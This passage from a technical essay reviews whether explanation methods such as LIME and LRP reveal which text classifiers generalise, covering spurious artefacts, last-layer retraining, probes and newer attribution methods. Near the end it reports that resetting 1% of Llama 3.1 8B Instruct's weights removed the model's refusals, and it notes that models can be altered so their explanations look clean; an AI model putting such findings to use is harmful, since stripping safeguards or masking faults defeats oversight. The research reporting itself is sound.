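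The evidence that pretraining helps is more consistent. Adding ELMo's vectors improved the LSTM by 13 points on Amazon reviews and 14 on Twitter but by only 2 on the original test, although it also made the model larger. RoBERTa held up better than BERT Large, and one of the largest differences between them is that RoBERTa was pretrained on more text.

A simple classifier can also benefit from pretraining if its input comes from a pretrained network. Buckmann and Hill (2025), in *Improving text classification*, found that logistic regression on a small language model's embeddings often did at least as well as large commercial models on 17 tasks. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that conventional classifiers on ready-made sentence embeddings recognised AI-written text in new domains more reliably than fully fine-tuned networks did.

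*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) compares several inputs for classifiers that detect harmful or manipulative prompts. On one new dataset, classifiers using weighted word counts and MiniLM, a small pretrained transformer, each scored 0.76, while simple readouts from the internal values of large language models scored 0.95. On harmless prompts that contained suspicious words, the false-alarm rates were 22% for word counts, 43% for MiniLM and 0% for the large-model readouts. Pretraining doesn't guarantee robustness, and results depend on which pretrained model supplies the classifier's inputs.

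The evidence on model size is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger versions of BERT and a related model did not have smaller drops in performance on new kinds of text. In the larger study by Calderon and colleagues, larger fine-tuned models had smaller drops, especially in classification. The amount of pretraining text doesn't by itself determine robustness either. GloVe, another set of ready-made word embeddings, was trained on about 840 billion words and word pieces, while BERT was trained on about 3 billion and was much more robust.

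Pretrained models may also look robust because the "new" texts are not new to them. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) examines this problem for images. CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned pictures, had seemed to show effective robustness, but the gain disappeared when the prediction of its accuracy used several original test sets instead of one. Similarly, BERT's pretraining data could include some text that resembles the new kind of review. This still benefits users, but the advantage may not extend to text unlike anything in the pretraining data.

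None of these studies compares a pretrained transformer with the same transformer trained only on the labelled texts, which would be the clearest way to separate the effects of pretraining and depth. On the present evidence, it is mainly pretrained networks that hold up better on new kinds of text, not deep networks in general. Depth probably helps indirectly, since the pretraining that helped most was done in networks with many layers. The newsgroup network had pretrained embeddings but no pretrained layers above them, so the good results of BERT and its successors are weak evidence of how it would handle new kinds of text.

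## Whether explanations show which classifier will generalise

Premise 5 is that a classifier whose relevance falls on better words is more accurate on new kinds of text. Testing this requires explanations for a set of classifiers and the accuracy of those same classifiers on new kinds of text. Arras and colleagues tested their classifiers only on newsgroup posts, so the evidence comes from other models.

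### Atheism and Christianity in newsgroups and on web pages

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained an SVM to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, using two of the twenty newsgroups. The SVM was nonlinear, unlike that of Arras and colleagues, and relied partly on words in the posts' headers. The header word "Posting" appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are from the atheism group.

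Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second SVM on posts from which they had removed many such words. They then collected 819 web pages on each subject to test both classifiers outside the newsgroups.

| Training posts | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The classifier that did better on the newsgroup test did worse on the web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people without training in machine learning to choose between the two classifiers using explanations of their predictions. Each person saw six posts, with up to six words highlighted for each classifier. The words came either from LIME or from a simpler method that removes the most influential words one by one. The posts were either chosen at random or selected to cover the words that mattered most often.

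Each of the four combinations had 100 participants, and people chose well in all of them. In *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, Singh reports 89% for the best combination, LIME with selected posts. Most participants said that one classifier's more meaningful words were critical to their choice.

This result supports premise 5, but the comparison was easy because the two SVMs differed only in faults that the researchers had already found and removed from one of them. The explanations also showed only which SVM would generalise better. The cleaned SVM still lost almost 20 points on the web pages, where guessing would get half of them right, and readers could not have predicted a loss of that size from its more sensible words.

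Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a simulation with many pairs of classifiers, adding ten artificial features that were correlated with one class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then selected pairs of random forests (models that combine many decision trees) whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5. A simulated user distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in an explanation and chose the classifier that depended on them less. This user picked the better classifier more often with LIME explanations of selected examples than with any other method tested. However, the simulated user knew from the start which features were bad, while a real user would have to work that out.

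People can sometimes tell from explanations which classifier will generalise. In another experiment, participants marked words in the explanations that the worse SVM should not use, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without them. Further participants then did the same with the retrained versions. Each round took one person 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took just under eleven minutes per classifier. After three rounds, the SVM used an average of 200 fewer words and was more accurate on the web pages, which the participants had never seen.

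Readers can also be wrong about which words are sensible. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) applies LIME to a naive Bayes classifier that separates posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92% accuracy. For one post, LIME selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". The paper calls these words relevant in content and says they make the model seem very credible. But David Sternlight was a frequent contributor to the cryptography group, and Netcom was an internet provider, so those two words reflect who posted there, as "keith" and "caltech" do in the atheism group. For a second post, LIME selected uninformative words, so a reader's opinion of this classifier would also depend on which post they saw.

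### The copyright tag on horse pictures

The horse-picture study, which Montavon and colleagues retell in their tutorial, is closer to the newsgroup study because it used LRP and compared a deep network with a model that has a linear readout. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) used PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs showing twenty kinds of object. The simpler classifier was a Fisher vector model, which combines descriptions of many small patches of a picture into one long list of numbers and passes it to a linear SVM. It recognised horses about as well as the network did, with an average precision of 80.45% against 81.60%.

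The network's relevance map highlighted the horse, while most of the Fisher vector model's relevance was in the bottom left corner, where some of the pictures had a copyright tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that about a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing the tags.

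Lapuschkin and colleagues checked the explanation by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector model could no longer recognise the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the maps because they show how the tag affects the predictions. Measuring accuracy on new horse pictures without tags would test premise 5 even more directly.

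The maps for boats showed that the Fisher vector model relied on the water below the boat, so Bach and colleagues similarly predicted that it would do much worse on boats out of the water. Lapuschkin and colleagues later tested both models on a picture of a shipwreck on land. The Fisher vector model classified it as an aeroplane, whereas the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat in the network. This result agrees with the prediction, but it comes from a single picture.

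Bach and colleagues concluded that the network bases its decisions on the object and ignores the context, and that the Fisher vector model uses context to make up for its lack of depth. They also measured how much each model used context by dividing the average relevance outside the object's frame by the average relevance inside it. Aeroplanes were among the classes for which the network used the least context.

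Lapuschkin and colleagues nevertheless found a fault in what was probably the same network, since it had the same scores in every class as the one from 2015. They grouped its relevance maps by similarity, using a method they call spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), and found that it recognised some aeroplanes by the padding, a border that the software adds to make a picture square. In aeroplane pictures this border is usually plain blue. Changing how the software filled the border strongly affected the network's output.

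People had already looked through the network's maps for all twenty classes and missed this. The Fisher vector model did have the worse fault for horses, but the network's better-looking maps didn't prove that it used only the objects. The network had also learned from other photographs beforehand, so depth isn't the only possible reason for its better maps.

### Switching off filters in a text network

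In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) used LRP to let people correct a text classifier. Their network has the same design as the one in the newsgroup study but only 30 filters, each covering two to four words.

For each filter, the researchers collected the phrases in the training texts to which LRP traces its maximum, and displayed them as a word cloud with the strongest phrases in the largest type. Ten crowd workers then said which class the cloud belonged to, if any. If the majority's answer didn't match the class for which the readout used the filter, the researchers disconnected the filter. They then retrained the readout without changing the remaining filters.

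They first tested whether people's ratings of the word clouds reflected how useful the filters were. In networks that classified restaurant reviews, they disabled the ten best-rated filters, the middle ten or the worst ten. Disabling the best ten harmed performance most, and disabling the worst ten slightly improved the F1 score.

They then repeated the test of Ribeiro and colleagues, training on 863 posts about atheism and Christianity and testing on web pages about the same subjects. Based on the workers' answers, they disabled an average of 14.33 of the 30 filters across three networks. The F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts and rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages. Disabling the same number of filters at random would be a useful comparison, because a smaller network may overfit less whichever filters it loses.

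Many of the prominent words for atheism were names such as "Keith", "Gregg" and "Schneider". This also weakens the contrast that Arras and colleagues found. A network with fixed embeddings and max-pooling can still learn contributors' names, and the published word lists for the newsgroup network cover only medicine, space and computer graphics, not the atheism group, where Keith Schneider was prominent.

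Gains were smaller when the training texts had no obvious artefacts. For clothing reviews, the workers rejected six filters. One responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in positive reviews but do not express an opinion. Removing the six filters slightly raised the average F1 score on reviews of music, restaurants and assorted products.

In a third experiment, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tried to reduce gender bias in networks that detect abusive language, which tended to label harmless texts about women as abusive. The workers' choices instead increased the bias on both test sets, because they had generally left on filters that responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". One annotator then disabled every filter that involved gendered words, 18 of 30 on average. This lowered three of the four measures of bias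 and left the fourth about the same, but it also reduced the F1 score on the original dataset by 4%. A word or phrase can therefore fit its class well and still be a poor basis for classifying other texts.

The approach worked less well on LSTMs, possibly because the word clouds did not describe their features accurately. Applying it to BERT would take a lot of work, since even the smaller version has 768 values before the readout.

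In 2019, two of the three researchers tested whether people can use the words highlighted in single predictions to tell which of two text networks is better. They tried several explanation methods, including LRP, and none produced impressive results. People seem to do better when a fault is as obvious as a header word, or when they see what a filter responds to across the whole training set.

### Training models to use the words that people choose

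If relevance on better words caused higher accuracy on new texts, training a model to have such relevance should raise its accuracy there. Explanation regularisation does this by adding a second term to the training objective:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,D(R,h).$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ penalises wrong predictions, $R$ contains the model's attributions for a text, and $h$ marks the words that people highlighted as the reason for its label. $D$ measures the difference between $R$ and $h$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to $D$.

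In 2022, Joshi and colleagues tested such training with ER-Test, which uses new datasets, minimally edited texts and specially written examples. Across two tasks and six datasets, the training had little effect on familiar kinds of text but sometimes led to large gains on new ones. This looks like good evidence for premise 5, provided that the gains came from the words.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov questioned this in 2025. A model can reduce the penalty by appearing to rely on the highlighted words under one attribution method, so they also measured that reliance with other methods. They concluded that earlier work had overstated how much the training increases this reliance, and that greater reliance did not seem to cause the gains on new texts. The penalty may help for a different reason, perhaps because any additional constraint keeps a model from fitting its training texts too closely.

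### Attributions against a small labelled sample

In 2022, Singhal and colleagues used attributions to predict which of several models would do best on a new kind of text. The models were about equally accurate on familiar text, and the researchers had only a few examples of the new kind. Attributions helped when they revealed a known flaw that was likely to reduce a model's accuracy on the new text. But measuring each model's accuracy on the few examples was surprisingly hard to beat, especially when the person choosing a model knew little about how the new text would differ.

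The two SVMs in the web-page experiment had accuracies of 57.3% and 69.0%. If their errors are independent, testing both on 50 labelled web pages would identify the better one about 89% of the time, which matches the share of people who identified it using LIME. Testing on 100 pages would raise this to about 96%. Labelling 50 pages is little work, so explanations are most useful when no examples of the new text exist yet, or when someone wants to know what to fix.

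### Explaining the mistakes of language models

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP to the mistakes of small language models. To explain why a model preferred a wrong word to a right one, they divided the difference between the two words' scores among the words of the text. In one example, the model wrote a comma even though the instructions ruled out commas. The word "commas" should have counted against the comma, but it did not in this model's attributions, although it clearly did in a larger model's.

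The method requires that the answer went wrong at a single point and that replacing a word would have let the model recover. Only 17.0% to 40.7% of the failures on each of four benchmarks met these and some further conditions, or about a fifth of all 926 failures.

In these selected cases, input-word attributions alone explained most failures in following instructions, writing code and using software tools. A substantial share of the mathematical mistakes remained unexplained, even after Tan and colleagues traced relevance through the layers. Whether a failure counts as explained is also partly a matter of opinion. Two annotators initially agreed on 47% to 71% of the cases, depending on the benchmark. After discussing the categories, they agreed on 88% of a set of coding failures.

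The attributions identify words that affect the model's predictions. In a sample of 60 misclassifications, masking the highest-ranked words changed the wrong prediction every time, after 1.7 words on average. When words were ranked by slopes alone, it took 3.7 words on average, and two of the wrong predictions did not change.

Tan and colleagues also found that larger models corrected many of the mistakes, and that the instructions then counted more strongly against the wrong word. They see this as evidence of real improvement, but some of the shift follows from the correction itself. The relevances roughly add up to the difference between the two scores, which has to change sign when a model switches to the right word. Only the way the shift is distributed over the text is additional evidence.

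This work starts from mistakes models have already made. An attribution that explains a known mistake can help a developer rewrite a prompt, but it doesn't show how often the model will fail on other prompts.

### What a complete attribution leaves open

In 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues published a theorem that limits what complete and linear attribution methods can reveal about a model's behaviour. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for an input and its average score over some reference inputs. A method is linear, in the theorem's sense, if each feature gets the attribution of its own function whenever the score is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature.

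SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. By the theorem, when the model is flexible, as neural networks are, these methods can do no better than random guessing at certain questions, including how the score would change if an input changed slightly and whether the model depends on a spurious feature.

A made-up example with a single input shows why. Let $x$ be the number of times a word occurs in a text, and suppose that two small networks compute the scores

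$$A(x)=2x,\qquad B(x)=6x-8\max(0,\,x-0.5).$$

Both networks' scores are 0 if the word is absent and 2 if it occurs once. A complete attribution method that uses an empty text as the reference must therefore attribute 2 to a single occurrence in both networks. But a second occurrence raises the first network's score to 4 and lowers the second's to 0.

The theorem does not cover LRP exactly, because LRP's relevances add up to the score itself, not to a difference from a reference, and they depend on how a network computes its score as well as on the result. But LRP has the same problem in this example. Under the rule of Arras and colleagues, which shares constants among the inputs, the word gets 6 from the first term of $B$ and −4 from the second, so its relevance is 2, the same as in $A$.

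If the constant −0.5 keeps its own share of the relevance instead, the word gets 6 − 8 = −2 in the second network. This equals gradient times input, and its sign is correct because the score is falling at this point. However, the word's relevance then no longer adds up to the score, and it still describes only the effect of small changes to this one text. AttnLRP isn't complete either, since softmax absorbs some of the relevance. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it directly, but this is no reason to think AttnLRP predicts behaviour on other texts any better.

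The theorem shows only that, in the worst case, an attribution cannot guarantee an answer. Attributions from ordinary trained networks could still usually be informative, and the examples of the header words and the copyright tag show that they can be very informative. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what one wants to know about a model, then running it repeatedly on suitable inputs to find out. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this when they moved the copyright tag.

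The theorem does not apply to linear models because they are not flexible enough. After subtracting a word's share of the constant from its relevance, dividing by the word's input value gives its weight, and the weights determine the model's score for every possible text.

### Finding a fault and ruling one out

A few explanations can be enough to find a common fault. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training posts, so the chance that six random posts from the same collection all lack it is $0.78^6$, or about 23%. Rare faults are much harder to find. A fault that affects 1% of posts would be absent from six random posts 94% of the time, and a reviewer would need about 300 posts for a 95% chance of seeing it. This assumes that the explanation highlights the right word and that the reviewer recognises it as a fault.

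Grouping explanations, as SpRAy does, makes a whole collection easier to examine, because a person can check a few groups much faster than hundreds of maps. For the Fisher vector model's horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups. One contained horses with riders, one contained hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two contained copyright tags, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. But the groups only reflect how the model behaves on the pictures analysed, and it may behave differently on new ones.

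Clean explanations do not rule out a hidden fault in a network, and a developer may even have altered the model to make its explanations look clean. Anyone can rule out some faults in a linear model by reading its weights. If "henry" has a weight of zero for every class, the name cannot contribute to any score. But the weights do not show how accurate the model will be on other text, because that also depends on whether words like "orbit" still indicate the same topics there.

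The word lists of Arras and colleagues suggest a specific prediction about their two classifiers. If the linear model depends more on contributors' names than the network does, it should lose more accuracy on posts about space that have been stripped of signatures, quotations and names. Running both classifiers on such posts would test this without further explanations. If the linear model did lose more accuracy, the lists would have revealed a real weakness, but training on cleaner posts might fix it without switching to a deep network.

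## What word relevance says about internal representations

The last of the six premises is that the network's advantage lies in its internal representation, the values from which the readout computes the class scores. Word relevance is a poor way to check this because it divides a class score among the words, and that score depends on the readout as well as the representation.

### Two small examples

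Suppose a network's hidden layer has two values for a post about space. The first measures the topic and is 2 because of the word "orbit". The second measures signatures and is 3 because of the name "henry". The score for the space group is a weighted sum of the two values.

| Readout weights | Score | Relevance of "orbit" | Relevance of "henry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |

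The hidden layer is the same in both rows, including the value for Henry's name. The name gets no relevance with the second readout, even though the network has learned it.

Two networks can also have different hidden layers and the same word relevances. In the first row of the table, each hidden value comes from one word. A second network could have two hidden units that each add the contributions of both words, 2 + 3 = 5, and readout weights of (0.5, 0.5). The score is again 5. Each unit receives a relevance of 2.5 and passes 1 to "orbit" and 1.5 to "henry", so the words end up with 2 and 3, as before.

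The difference matters when someone wants the classifier to ignore Henry's name. Setting one readout weight to zero does this in the first network, but no readout can separate the name from the topic in the second, because both hidden units mix them in the same proportion.

If a network consists of two layers of weighted sums with nothing in between, there are endless such variants. For weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and any invertible matrix $A$,

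$$W_2W_1x=(W_2A^{-1})(AW_1)x.$$

The two sides have different hidden values, $W_1x$ and $AW_1x$, but the same scores for every input. Their gradients are also the same, so gradient times input gives each word the same relevance on both sides. LRP with the proportional rule does too, if there are no constants or stabiliser. With ReLU between the layers, the two sides give the same scores for every input only for some matrices $A$, such as those that reorder the units.

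Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed two-layer linear networks of this kind and ran simulations with nonlinear ones. They found that a network must organise its hidden layer around the task to resist noise in its weights, but not to achieve low error on new data or to resist noise in the input. In the other direction, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that similar representations support any task derived from the input similarly well, whatever readouts the two models have.

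### Retraining only the readout

Something like the first example happens in real text classifiers. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks as usual on data with a spurious feature. They then replaced the readout with a new one trained on a small held-out set, leaving the other layers unchanged. The held-out set contained equally many examples of each combination of class and spurious feature, so the feature was no longer correlated with the class.

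Two of their datasets consist of text, and they used BERT for both. In MultiNLI, the collection that McCoy and colleagues used for their 100 copies of BERT, the spurious feature is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence. About 76% of the training pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with a third of all pairs. In CivilComments, the model classifies online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and the spurious feature is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims. About 16% of the training comments with such a mention are toxic, compared with 8% of the others.

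Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment as part of a larger study, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022). The table shows worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model performs worst.

| Study and dataset | Original readout | New readout |
|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues, MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Izmailov and colleagues, MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% |
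| Kirichenko and colleagues, CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% |
| Izmailov and colleagues, CivilComments | 61.0% | 78.8% |

The two studies grouped the comments differently, so their figures for CivilComments are not comparable. In the first study, average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.1% on MultiNLI and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments. Some loss is expected, since a spurious feature helps on data where it correlates with the class.

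Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the readout's weights are at fault, not the features themselves. *Complexity Matters* (2024) supports this, finding that retraining the readout works by lowering the weights of the hidden units that carry the spurious feature. One would expect "never" to lose relevance for the class "contradiction" under the new readout, even though the representation is the same.

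Even training designed to make a whole network robust seems to help mainly by improving the readout. Izmailov and colleagues tested group DRO, which trains all layers to reduce the error on the worst group. With training stopped at the best point, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.5% on MultiNLI and 80.4% on CivilComments. Training a new readout did not improve these models further, but it brought ordinarily trained models close to the same level.

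The representations still contained the spurious feature. In a further experiment on MultiNLI, the researchers trained two new readouts on the same hidden values, one to predict the class and the other to detect negation words, and measured worst-group accuracy.

| Model | Class | Negation words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, pretrained, before training on MultiNLI | 37.4% | 69.9% |
| BERT, pretrained, after training | 73.8% | 83.6% |
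| BERT, not pretrained, after training | 45.4% | 94.9% |
| DeBERTa-Large, pretrained, after training | 84.8% | 68.3% |

Training on MultiNLI made both the class and the negation words easier to read from pretrained BERT. The third row shows the same deep network without pretraining, a comparison missing from the studies of new kinds of text. Its hidden values revealed negation words almost perfectly but the relation between the sentences poorly. So on this task, depth did not produce a good representation without pretraining.

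Retraining the readout is a limited remedy. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, compared it with ordinary training on the same total amount of data. Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Without labels for the spurious feature, ordinary training on MultiNLI was more robust than any version of retraining they tried. The remedy therefore requires knowing the spurious feature or finding a substitute for the missing labels. Even so, one fixed representation can support both a worse readout and a better one.

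Some networks resemble the second example, where no readout can separate the two words. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) studied a network that classified pictures of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training pictures had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. A new readout raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64% to 86%. But the new readout still used some hidden units that responded to the lesion when it was alone and to the patch when there was one.

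The problem can be worse if the spurious feature always occurs with the class. In an image experiment of this kind, *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that retraining raised accuracy from 49% to 68%, well short of the 88% baseline. The last hidden layer probably no longer contained some of the information the readout needed.

The published word lists for Arras and colleagues' newsgroup network contain no names. The network's filters may not distinguish names, or they may do so but the readout may give the results little weight. The lists cannot show which is true. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues came closest to testing this when they disconnected filters in a network of the same design and retrained the readout, which improved that network's results on web pages.

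### The same picture from two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that good output does not guarantee a good representation. Each of their networks draws a picture by taking the position of a pixel as input and computing its colour, so one picture shows the output for every possible input. A similar map shows the value of any hidden unit at every position.

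The pictures come from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated them. One was a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layers, started it from random weights, and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method, to reproduce the skull. The copy looks the same as the original.

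The hidden units of the two networks differ. In the evolved network, their maps are mostly symmetric, and different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes or mouth. In the trained copy, the maps form an irregular patchwork, and the two sides of the face match only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the copy it produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation fractured, because the network computes the same thing separately in several places, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each other.

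Word relevance could entirely miss a difference in how orderly two networks' hidden layers are. Two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients wherever gradients exist, so they have the same gradient-times-input values there. LRP can give them different values, depending on its rules and how it treats constants, but those values would not show which network has the more orderly hidden layer.

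The copy still looked disorganised when Kumar and colleagues examined the combinations of units along which the hidden values vary most, and when they changed the weights in random directions. They ran these checks because a concept can correspond to a combination of units, so the copy might have looked orderly along other axes. The comparison favours the evolved network, because the copy has to imitate a skull that the evolved network simply draws. The detailed comparison also covers only three pictures.

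Kumar and colleagues have weaker evidence from language. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but always answered 10 instead of 9 for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as a sign that the model uses separate mechanisms for different objects. The wrong answer could have other causes, though, and they acknowledge that such errors may disappear in larger models. They add that the separate mechanisms could persist even if a model's answers no longer reveal them.

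Later evidence is mixed. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites some studies in which language models do arithmetic with separate rules of thumb, and others in which they first form an abstract version of the problem that does not depend on its wording. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence represented independent parts of the problem separately, even when they had the capacity to represent them jointly. For picture networks, *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) finds that gradient descent can reach orderly solutions, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns.

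In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), including two members of the original group, tried to make trained networks more orderly. They trained a second network to compress and rebuild the first network's hidden values, and penalised the first for values the second could not rebuild. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had more regular hidden units than an ordinary one and produced nearly identical output.

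They also trained transformers on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic with the whole numbers from 0 to 96. In such tasks, networks often memorise the training problems long before they can solve new ones. With the most effective penalty, the median run learned to solve new problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps. This is better evidence that the organisation of hidden layers matters, although the task is very different from sorting newsgroup posts. Another follow-up, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), examines whether networks with orderly representations keep what they have learned when they learn something new.

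### What a linear model has instead

The linear model in the newsgroup study applies 70,631 weights per class directly to the word counts, so "class representation" could mean the weights for a class. The network's counterpart would be its 800 readout weights for that class, but comparing the two sets makes little sense because one applies to words and the other to filter results. If "robust" means unchanged by retraining, the linear model's weights are more robust because its training has a single best solution.

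The term could also mean the values from which a model computes the class. For the linear model, these are the weighted word counts, which are the same for all classes. Training does not change them, so retraining the model's readout amounts to retraining the whole model.

Word counts represent each word separately, so a new readout can ignore "henry" without affecting "orbit". In Kumar and colleagues' terms, this representation is perfectly factored but also fractured, because "doctor" and "physician" share nothing in it. The network's filters can respond to both words, but Jacovi and colleagues found that one filter may also respond to several unrelated kinds of phrase. Which representation holds up better would then depend on how the data change. Separate values for each word make the classifier easy to correct if a regular contributor leaves the group, while shared filters are more useful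 if new posts use synonyms that never occurred in training.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property from a network's hidden values while the network stays fixed. Alain and Bengio described linear probes in 2016. The new readouts of Kirichenko and colleagues and the detectors for negation words work the same way.

An accurate probe shows that the hidden values contain the information in an accessible form, but not that the classifier uses it. In the example with readout weights of (1, 0), a probe could detect Henry's name perfectly even though the name has no effect on the score. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes a similar gap between representations and outputs in language models that fail at a simple counting task.

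One could test premise 6 by training the same kind of linear probe on the word counts, on averaged word embeddings and on the network's 800 filter results, using the same posts each time. The test texts would have to come from another source, such as web pages on the same subjects. It would support the premise if the filter results gave the highest accuracy for several retrained networks. If they beat the word counts but not the averaged embeddings, the improvement would be due to the embeddings. A network with random filters would also be a useful control, because even untrained filters pass on some information from the embeddings.

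*Train Once, Transfer Where?* comes fairly close to such a test by comparing detectors for harmful prompts. On a new dataset, detectors that read the hidden values of large language models did much better than those that used word counts. The smaller transformer MiniLM did not, so the result does not extend to deep networks in general.

### Relevance inside the network

LRP computes relevances for hidden units before it computes them for words. In the two networks with identical word relevances, the hidden units have relevances of 2 and 3 in one network and 2.5 and 2.5 in the other, so LRP can show that the networks differ. But hidden-unit relevances also depend on the readout. With readout weights of (1, 0), the signature unit has a relevance of zero even though its activation is 3.

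A hidden unit's relevance also doesn't explain what the unit responds to, which is why Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues made word clouds for their filters. Some concepts may not correspond to single units at all. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) sets out a common hypothesis in which the hidden values $h$ are the sum of one vector $c_i$ for each concept present. If this is true, a linear readout with weights $w$ and no constant divides the score among concepts:

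$$s=\langle w,h\rangle=\sum_i\langle w,c_i\rangle.$$

Such relevances would support premise 6 only if they fell on concepts that still indicate the same topics in new kinds of text. The linear model would also need a comparable measure, for example one that sorts its words into the same concepts and adds up their relevances.

Newer methods check the importance of internal parts by intervening in the model. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) ranks parts of language models, such as attention heads and single neurons. During training, the method keeps the highest-ranked parts mostly unchanged and moves the others towards the values they would have for a contrasting text. It then adjusts the ranking so that the model keeps its original answer with as few parts as possible. The number of parts to keep varies at random, so the same ranking can be used for any number.

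On a benchmark of tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, this ranking outperformed AttnLRP, gradient times input and the other methods tested. Rankings from one task also transferred to related tasks. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem on complete and linear attributions doesn't apply, because the method produces a ranking instead of dividing a score into shares, and it optimises the result of the intervention directly.

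The same approach works for weights. Arora and colleagues looked for the weight changes that make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, refuse some requests. When they reset 1% of its weights to their values before that training, the model stopped refusing but kept its other abilities. This is stronger evidence about a model's internals than a word list, because the researchers changed the weights and observed the effect.

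In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs less computation and is closer to LRP. They start with the readout weights for one output word and pass them backwards through the model, which gives each layer its own set of weights. Multiplying these by the layer's values gives each part's contribution to the score. When they blanked the words the method ranked highest in film reviews, the average probability of the right answer fell to 69%, compared with 84% when they blanked random words. Keeping only the highest-ranked words gave 99.5%, compared with 86% for keeping random ones.

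Both groups tested their methods on transformers. Neither group compared a deep text classifier with a linear one, nor did the last-layer studies or Kumar and colleagues. Attribution to weights would add little for the linear model, because each weight already belongs to one word and one class.

A method of this kind could support premise 6 if it found that networks use the same parts for familiar and unfamiliar texts, and that networks with more of this overlap are more accurate on the unfamiliar ones. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) examines such a link for arithmetic. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out a task. A similar study of topic classifiers would need many networks with about the same accuracy on familiar posts, since otherwise the networks that did better on unfamiliar posts might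 simply be better classifiers overall.
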